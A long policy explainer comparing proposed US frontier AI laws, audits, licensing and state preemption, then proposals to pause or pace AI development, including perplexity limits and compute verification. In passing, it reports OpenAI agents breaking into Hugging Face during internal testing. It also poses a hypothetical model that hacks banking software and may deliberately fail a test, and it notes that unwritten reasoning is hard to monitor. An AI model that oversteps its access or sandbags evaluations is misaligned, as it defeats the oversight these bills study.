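Outside auditors have less to lose from unfavorable findings, though the developer usually pays them too. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would bar developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other or making the fee depend on the result. The auditor could request access to any records, staff and systems the job requires. The developer could require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and could restrict their note-taking. The auditor would then write a report, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

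The yearly audit in the July bill checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily even if its models were dangerous. For the largest developers, the bill adds a second outside body, an independent verification organisation, to judge whether the framework itself is good enough.

Embedded evaluators see more because they are there while the work is going on. An auditor who arrived shortly before release would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. Legislators can miss such cases too. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill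 Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's model was unreleased and still being tested, so it apparently would have met neither condition.

Either the developer or the government can pay an embedded evaluator. An evaluator paid by the developer can raise an alarm only as far as the contract allows. Even a government evaluator may come to see things the company's way after working alongside its engineers for a year.

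An industry standards body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed would test every member's models against the same standards. He based the idea on the body that polices American stockbrokers, which is funded mainly by fees from the firms it oversees. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering something similar three days after Hassabis's essay. Such a body would suit a White House that wants some checks but no new regulator. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the administration's March framework opposed a new federal body to write AI rules and favored industry-led standards. The danger is that companies that write the tests together will choose tests they can all pass.

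One option is for the government to test AI models instead of the companies. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model without taking part in the testing. With the weights, testers can run checks that are impossible through a chat window, such as retraining the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

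Most later proposals assign testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, examined a framework that would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. It found that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could go ahead with the release if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, it would miss deadlines regularly, and developers could release models after a short delay without a completed evaluation.

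People disagree about whether government employees should do the testing. The Institute notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry that doesn't exist yet. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers private verifiers, arguing that they have more expertise and capacity and that competition will keep them improving. Commerce would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a catastrophe threatens. But competition improves auditors only if their customers want thorough audits, and developers may prefer quick ones.

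Licensing gives the decision to the government, which must approve a model or a company before it can go ahead. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants the government to license both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new authority funded by charter fees. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would have to apply.

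A licensing office can fail by being slow, which holds back harmless or useful models along with dangerous ones. It can also approve a dangerous model, and people may then be less careful because the government has checked it.

### Four American bills

Anthropic quietly showed its draft bill to legislators in October 2026. Three rivals were under discussion by early December, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and Trahan announced a revision on 19 November. Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and a Republican, both appeared shortly before 4 December. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal that is also called the SAFE AI Act.)

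Each of the three rivals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table uses the July text for how FRONTIER would work and the November revision for how it would treat state law.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Licensed verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
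| How the government stops a model | Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | It withholds approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release or orders an emergency halt |
| What would justify stopping it | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", which uses the same figures | No approval, no release | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
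| Stronger state laws | Overrides some of them | Survive | Survive | Survive |

FRONTIER uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft, where journalists and campaigners have attacked them as an alarmingly high bar, so the two texts differ mainly in whom the government must convince, and of what.

Anthropic's draft bill would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Baker Botts explains that the department could do so only by asking a federal judge in the District of Columbia.

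*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin on further requirements for stopping a model. Calvin says the head of the agency would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that conclusion. The judge would also have to consider how stopping the model would hurt the developer, but the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider how leaving it running might hurt everyone else. Calvin thinks the draft could make it harder to stop a frontier model than it is under existing law.

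FRONTIER's July text lets the Commerce Secretary issue an order without a judge, and the order takes effect when the company receives it. A final order needs a written statement of the facts and reasons, while a provisional one needs only a preliminary basis. An order can also be partial, for example by allowing only some customers to use the model.

The July text's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" is also easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the limits. On a literal reading, which a company's lawyers would surely dispute, the Secretary only has to find that the risk exists now, even if the harm may be a year away.

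A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an official who can stop a model by signing an order can also do it to punish a company. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the government banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers Anthropic's draft weaker than FRONTIER, but grants that someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

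That argument supports having a judge, but not the rest of what Calvin describes. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they have to, so going to court need not cause much delay. The heavier burden is proving that nothing short of stopping the model would work. A legislature worried about grudges could require a judge's approval and still let the judge act on a strong suspicion.

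The bills also cover different companies. Anthropic's June framework, on which its draft builds, covers a company only if it trains very large models and passes one of two financial tests. Baker Botts gives these as annual AI revenue of over $500 million or annual AI research spending of over $1 billion. The July FRONTIER text has three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The emergency orders can reach any of these companies.
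- A "large" developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months.

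Because the rules apply only to companies that meet both the spending and sales thresholds, a research company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not need a safety framework, a yearly audit or a verifier, however capable its model. Anthropic's version would cover that company because meeting either threshold is enough.

The SAFE draft takes an ambitious approach to liability, holding developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Trahan's separate discussion draft, the CLAIM Act, would similarly let people sue when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person, according to National Law Review. FRONTIER relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The fine for a single violation could reach $365 million over a year, enough to ruin a young company but bearable for one that earns tens of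 billions. Anthropic's June framework handled this better by tying penalties to global revenue and raising them for repeat offenders, as Quartz (2026) reports.

None of the testing would start soon. Hashim and colleagues call timing the SAFE draft's biggest problem because most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. FRONTIER might be no faster. Under the July text, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first one being licensed.

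### One model under all four

Suppose a company called Larkspur has trained a model called Tern. Larkspur is big enough to meet every threshold above, and all four laws are fully in force. In 4 of 20 test attempts, Tern breaks into a copy of the software that banks use to settle payments with one another. Larkspur's staff think a real attack would do between $300 million and $3 billion of damage, most likely less than $1 billion. The company plans to release Tern in six weeks, with a filter that blocks most hacking requests.

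Under Anthropic's draft, a registered evaluator who judged the risk imminent would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce would then need to persuade a judge that an attack costing over $1 billion was foreseeable and near. Larkspur would answer that its best estimate is lower and that the filter is enough. It might also offer to release Tern only to banks for the first two months. If Calvin has read the draft correctly, a workable alternative like that would probably defeat Commerce's request. Tern would most likely be released on time, perhaps with a better filter, because companies dislike going to court.

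Under FRONTIER, nobody has to approve Tern in advance. If the verifier decides that Tern's new ability has made Larkspur's safeguards inadequate, it must report this within seven days. Larkspur then has a week to respond, and the verifier has another week to judge the response, so the process takes at most three of the six weeks. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must also alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could order Larkspur to supply Tern only to banks until the banks have repaired their software. An estimate that runs up to $3 billion might well count as a material risk of passing the $1 billion limit, even if the most likely figure is below it.

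Under MONITOR, the burden of persuasion is on Larkspur. Four successes in twenty may show a real ability that would improve with practice, or the testers may have set up the copy carelessly. An official who can't tell which can ask for more tests, and Larkspur can't release Tern while it runs them.

The SAFE draft would place government evaluators at Larkspur to test Tern before the company's own engineers began to use it. The evaluators could follow up on the four successes themselves, and the Secretary could block the release if the danger seemed unacceptable. If Tern was released anyway and later broke into a bank's systems while doing an innocent task for a customer, the bank could try to hold Larkspur liable.

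If Tern had succeeded 19 times out of 20 and the banks needed a year to make repairs, the government would have a good chance of stopping it under any of the four. Suppose instead that Tern had failed all 20 attempts, but one engineer suspected it had recognised the test and failed on purpose. No judge would halt a model on that evidence, and a Secretary would struggle to give a factual basis for an order. A licensing official could withhold approval until somebody had looked into it, but she could also withhold approval because of a rumour or because she disliked the company.

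### Rules already in place

While Congress considered these bills, the White House relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it.

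The accord has had some practical effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which oversees it, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. That is much sooner than any of the bills would require. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can ignore them, and so far nobody is legally required to tell the public.

The accord also gives a misleading picture of how much power the government already uses. The government suspended Anthropic's models in June with no AI safety law behind it, and Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies that object to licensing on principle therefore have to compare it with informal approval under unpublished rules, and some may prefer the licence.

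The European Union already has the power that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of FRONTIER's threshold, poses systemic risk. Developers test their own models first and must reduce the risks they find. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

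The European system lets developers assess their own models but gives the Commission strong powers to intervene afterwards. Developers don't need permission before release, so the Commission may act late, and a recall does little once an open-weight model is on thousands of computers. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. However, for a company with $50 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, which is large enough to concern its directors.

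Within the United States, Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 weeks before Obernolte and Trahan released the first draft of their federal bill in June, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Unlike the California and New York laws, SB 315 requires independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. Developers generally offer the same model throughout the country, so people in other states will also learn something about the model they use from an audit that Illinois requires.

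### One national rulebook, or a federal floor?

Many companies would rather have Congress decide than the states. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues for a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

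The complaint about many rulebooks is reasonable. If three states each require a different audit, a developer pays three times to answer much the same question, and its safety staff lose time to paperwork. CCIA's $600 billion estimate is less convincing. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from businesses adopting AI faster, which depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and only a few of those, chiefly in California, New York and Illinois, address catastrophic risk from frontier models. Overriding those three states' laws would presumably have little effect on whether a business such as a dental practice buys a chatbot.

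Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a weak federal law overriding state laws could leave the public with less protection than before. They also point out that Congress may take years to correct a mistake, whereas when one state tries a rule, others can copy it or learn to avoid it.

Supporters of preemption have mostly been losing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, says this provision drew the most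 opposition. The July FRONTIER text was narrower and barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

Trahan's November revision changed this into a federal floor, which cancels weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones alone. She may have lost a partner over the change, since Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, also says he would reject a federal law that stopped states from setting stronger rules.

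By contrast, Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, compared the draft with Anthropic's June framework, in which the company had said that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's. He thought the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law. Calvin objected that the draft would also stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model. By 30 November, Amodei was himself asking for a federal floor.

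A federal minimum standard would not spare companies from duplicate audits, because Illinois could still require one audit and New York another. Congress could reduce the duplication without weakening the requirements by letting a federal audit satisfy any state rule covering the same questions, while allowing states to add questions of their own.

National Law Review considers Congress far less likely to preempt state AI laws after the Democrats' victories in November. It also expects many AI bills of every kind to fail, since Trump can veto them and most need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats who want binding audits cannot pass them alone, so Republicans who want a single set of national rules can offer to support audits in exchange.

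### Can small companies afford the rules?

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on an argument about fixed costs. Audits, safety frameworks and the lawyers they require cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company. If these cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million spends half and probably gives up or sells itself to the larger company. The large developer can therefore support the rule sincerely and still benefit from it.

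Supporters answer that the rules exempt small companies. A statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office says that tying FRONTIER to heavy spending on AI research leaves smaller innovators free to build new technology. The start-up with $40 million in revenue would fall below the bill's second tier and avoid most of the $20 million cost. This kind of threshold reverses Sacks's argument, because only large companies bear the heavy costs.

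The argument about start-ups is therefore a weak objection to FRONTIER or to Anthropic's framework, but a stronger one to Jayapal's charters, which small companies would need too. A company just below a threshold also has a reason to stop growing or to arrange its accounts to stay under it.

The exemption creates a different problem because a small model may be as dangerous as a large one, a concern Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power, and they can train a cheap model on an expensive one's answers. A company with thirty employees might one day train a model that can do what Tern does, and no verifier would examine it.

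FRONTIER's July text handles this badly. It requires officials to review the thresholds at least every two years and to account for efficiency gains, but it allows them only to raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law if small models became dangerous. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows the Energy Secretary to propose a new definition of the models it covers, subject to a vote in Congress. The EU lets the Commission add individual models that fall below its threshold, which seems the most sensible of the three approaches.

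Regulators could instead cover any model with dangerous abilities, whatever its size. But finding out what a model can do requires testing, and if every start-up must pay for that test, Sacks's objection applies again. A cheap screening test would reduce the burden on start-ups, provided the government ran it or paid for it. Only models with alarmingly high scores would go on to the expensive examination.

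### Who pays the evaluator?

Size thresholds don't prevent another kind of capture, in which large companies influence the people who examine them. If there are about five frontier developers, a private verifier has about five possible customers, and losing one could cost it a fifth of its income or more. A developer can put pressure on verifiers without offering a bribe, because it can hire a more agreeable one the next year and everyone in the business will know the reason for the switch.

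Bullock worries about Anthropic's draft, which would require evaluators to register but not to hold a licence. He expects them to compete by offering developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. He adds that Anthropic may choose a strict evaluator for itself but would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

FRONTIER's July text tries to prevent this by making verifiers answer to the government. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, submit a testing plan and report where its money comes from. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, since one that reports every weakness is likely to keep its licence. But verifiers might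 also protect themselves by listing so many trivial faults that a serious one is hard to notice.

The same bill makes verifiers almost impossible to sue. If a model they approved kills people, the families would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. The bill protects verifiers this way because few firms would risk checking a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless audit, and that penalty comes after the harm.

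Some industry groups worry instead that outside evaluators will reveal too much of what they learn. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a policy director at the trade group NetChoice said that compulsory audits could put trade secrets at risk. This is a fair concern about auditors who work for several competitors at once. FRONTIER's confidentiality rules partly address it, but each restriction also makes it easier for a developer to withhold information from the auditor. The bill therefore requires verifiers to state in their reports any limits on what they could see.

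Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, don't depend on a developer's fees, but they have other loyalties. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, and the White House wants the country to dominate AI. Councillor Clem objected to the same conflict in Cambridge in 1976, in agencies that both promote and regulate a technology.

Another possibility is to separate paying for an evaluator from choosing one. Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and the regulator could assign each of them an evaluator and change the assignment every few years. A developer then couldn't fire an evaluator for reporting problems. There would still be a shortage of qualified evaluators, many of whom have worked for one of the five developers or hope to.

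## Who wants AI development slowed or stopped, and how would it be done?

A developer could pass every audit in those bills and still build new models faster than the auditors can study them. People who worry about this have made four demands. A fixed pause stops some kind of work for a set period. A conditional pause begins when somebody finds a danger and ends when developers have dealt with it. Pacing lets the work continue more slowly. Prohibition bans a kind of AI, usually until certain conditions hold. News reports tend to call all four a slowdown, but someone can want one and think another reckless. Amodei, for example, wants pacing and opposes a pause.

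### The six-month letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules.

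More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* lists Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories, and notes that Amodei and Altman did not sign. No major developer agreed to pause.

The letter gave no way to measure "more powerful than GPT-4", so a company could have argued that its next model fell below that threshold. The six-month pause could also have ended before the safety work succeeded. A developer could have spent the pause buying chips, then trained a much larger model as soon as it ended. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the harm AI already does, opposed the letter because they thought it drew attention to hypothetical threats and away from present misuse.

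### Pausing when a test fails

Later in 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, proposed a pause with a trigger. Their paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, has five steps. Take Larkspur again, the invented developer whose model Tern broke into copies of banking software:

1. Larkspur, or an auditor, tests Tern for dangerous abilities.
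2. Tern fails the tests, so Larkspur stops certain work on it, such as further training or the planned release.
3. Other developers learn that someone has found a dangerous ability, and they pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the ability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange a pause in AI development. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to do so. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Or a law could require the tests and the pause.

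Under this scheme, nobody has to guess in advance how long the safety work will take. But it gives Larkspur a reason to test gently, because a failed test stops its own work and shows its rivals that the ability is within reach. A shared auditor would help with this problem. Related work is also hard to define. Tern probably hacks well because it writes good code, which every developer wants its models to do.

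### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. Signatories included Bengio, Wozniak and Geoffrey Hinton, along with political opponents such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

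The statement was probably easy for such different people to sign because it left out the details. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a ban on developing one has to stop some earlier activity. The statement doesn't specify which activity, or who would decide whether scientists agree.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) filled in many of these details the next month with a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, so developers could keep using today's frontier models but could not train new ones like them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be housed in a monitored facility. States would also ban research into more efficient training, because better methods would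 let someone build a dangerous model within the limit. The ban would last until AI could be developed without the risk of catastrophe. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for this did not exist.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI and other AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 staff signed it. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Employees can ask their own managers to slow down, but a company that slows alone falls behind, whereas a law would slow its competitors too.

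Two months later, Pachocki (2026) explained his own reasons in *An Alien Mind*. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety requirements, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

| Demand | Example | When it starts | When it ends |
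|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | The 2023 letter | Immediately | After at least six months |
| Conditional pause | GovAI's scheme | When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities | When developers meet agreed safety thresholds |
| Pacing | The employees' letter; Amodei's waiting period | In Amodei's version, with each new frontier model | In Amodei's version, after 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
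| Prohibition | The 2025 statement; MIRI's agreement | Immediately, or when states sign | When experts agree that development is safe; the 2025 statement also requires public support |

### What a 60-day wait would do

Amodei's proposed waiting period would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

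Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, and each generation helps build the next. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, a 60-day wait would lengthen the interval to 180 days, and the company would produce two generations a year instead of three. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days, or about 1.7 generations a year.

But the work doesn't stop. Engineers carry on with the previous model, which has already served its wait. If they work at 80% of the speed the new model would allow, they get 48 days' worth of work done in 60 days and lose only 12. In general:

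interval = normal interval + wait × (1 − relative speed with the older model)

With a relative speed of 0.8, the interval is 120 + 60 × 0.2 = 132 days, only 10% longer. With a 90-day wait, it is 138 days.

The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If removing all that help would cut the speed by about half, losing only the newest model should cut it by less. On that assumption, a 60-day wait would delay each generation of models by roughly 30 days at most, and probably by much less.

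Gould and Bostock (2026) find the same problem in a more detailed calculation, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They added the wait to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which estimates how AI progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two", much longer than either delay. The figures depend on the forecasting model, which could be badly wrong.

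A defender of Amodei could reply that the wait is meant to prevent a runaway, and that buying time is a separate matter. If AI systems could one day build their own successors in a week, fifty generations might fit into a year. With a 60-day wait before each new model is allowed to help build the next, only about six could. The wait would then matter most when progress is fastest. But Gould and Bostock's forecast already includes accelerating progress, and the total delay is still small. A larger delay would need a longer wait, or limits on the older model too.

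Anthropic's version exempts safety work, which is sensible because the wait is meant to give safety researchers time. But the exemption would be hard to police in a law, because a developer could honestly describe much capability research as safety research. Pachocki points out that progress in alignment has been closely tied to progress in general ability. One of his examples is training models on human feedback, which helped align early AI assistants and also made them useful.

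### Measuring intelligence by perplexity

OpenAI would limit how capable models become, and it wants to measure this partly by perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly the real next token surprises it. Raschka describes it as the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then:

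log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.01, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.01) / 4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of about 0.80.

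In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports how the company's models scored on its internal code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. He expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

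Perplexity may show that new abilities are coming even if nobody knows what they are, while a test for dangerous abilities finds only what the testers thought to look for. A limit on computing power gets weaker as developers learn to do more with each chip, so a METR researcher speaking in a personal capacity, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone.

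A limit on perplexity would also be relevant to OpenAI's worry about reasoning that models don't write out. Pachocki links such reasoning partly to better pretraining, which perplexity measures, so the limit would apply to the kind of intelligence that is hardest to monitor.

However, a model can become more dangerous without its perplexity changing, because developers train it further after pretraining and teach it to reason in steps before it answers. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable.

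Ivanov tries to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He compared the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over, especially because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. He also thinks half speed might be the right amount of slowing.

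Perplexity can also rank models wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity can be less accurate. For example, Anna's and Ben's models might each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Anna's model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all ten right with a log-perplexity of 0.67. Ben's model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions and 0.4 on the last. It gets the last one wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.19 because it gives the other nine right answers such high probabilities.

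Comparing models from different companies is even harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "waterworks" a probability of 0.25. One treats it as a single token and gets a log-perplexity of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 0.5, and gets 0.69, though it predicted the word no better. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring error per byte of text, which would remove this difference, but companies would also need to share test texts.

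Under a legal limit, companies would also have a reason to make their scores look worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be brilliant at everything else. An inspector would have to look for subtler versions of the same trick.

Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people, although Altman and Brockman want limits relative to people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were clearly not smarter than people. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, but, as Constantin notes, it has not specified where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

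Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, according to thezvi, who complains that it has not named a concrete alternative measure. A developer could use perplexity to decide when a model needs closer study, and tests of dangerous abilities to decide what to do next.

### A legal limit on growth

The House's draft SAFE AI Act also includes a power to limit how fast AI capability grows, much like the annual limit OpenAI suggested in 2023. Unlike a perplexity ceiling, a growth limit lets developers reach any level of capability, as long as they do so slowly enough.

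Suppose officials used the Epoch index and let scores rise 8 points a year, about half the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites as the recent frontier trend. Developers learn a model's score only after training it, so a company might aim for a gain of 8 points and get 13, using up more than a year and a half of its allowance. The government would then have to keep the company from using a finished model, in practice by imposing a long waiting period.

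Officials would also have to choose between limiting each company's growth separately and setting one ceiling for all of them. If each company could add 8 points to its own best score, the law would preserve the leader's advantage. Slower companies could catch up under a shared ceiling, and the leader would have less to gain from expensive research. Anthropic and OpenAI might well disagree about which rule is fairer, depending on which company was ahead.

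Under the draft, officials could not use the power for 18 months, long enough for developers who produce a new generation every four months to release about four more.

### How would anyone check?

Each kind of limit needs different evidence. To check a waiting period, an evaluator inside the company would read records of which models its engineers and agents had used, and for what. To check a perplexity limit, inspectors would need to run the model themselves, on text the developer hadn't seen, and confirm that it was the same model the company used. A limit on training is the easiest to check from outside, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

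Yonadav Shavit described how governments could verify that developers follow rules on AI training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would take snapshots from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the record. Governments would also track who owned the chips, to prevent anyone from running a secret cluster.

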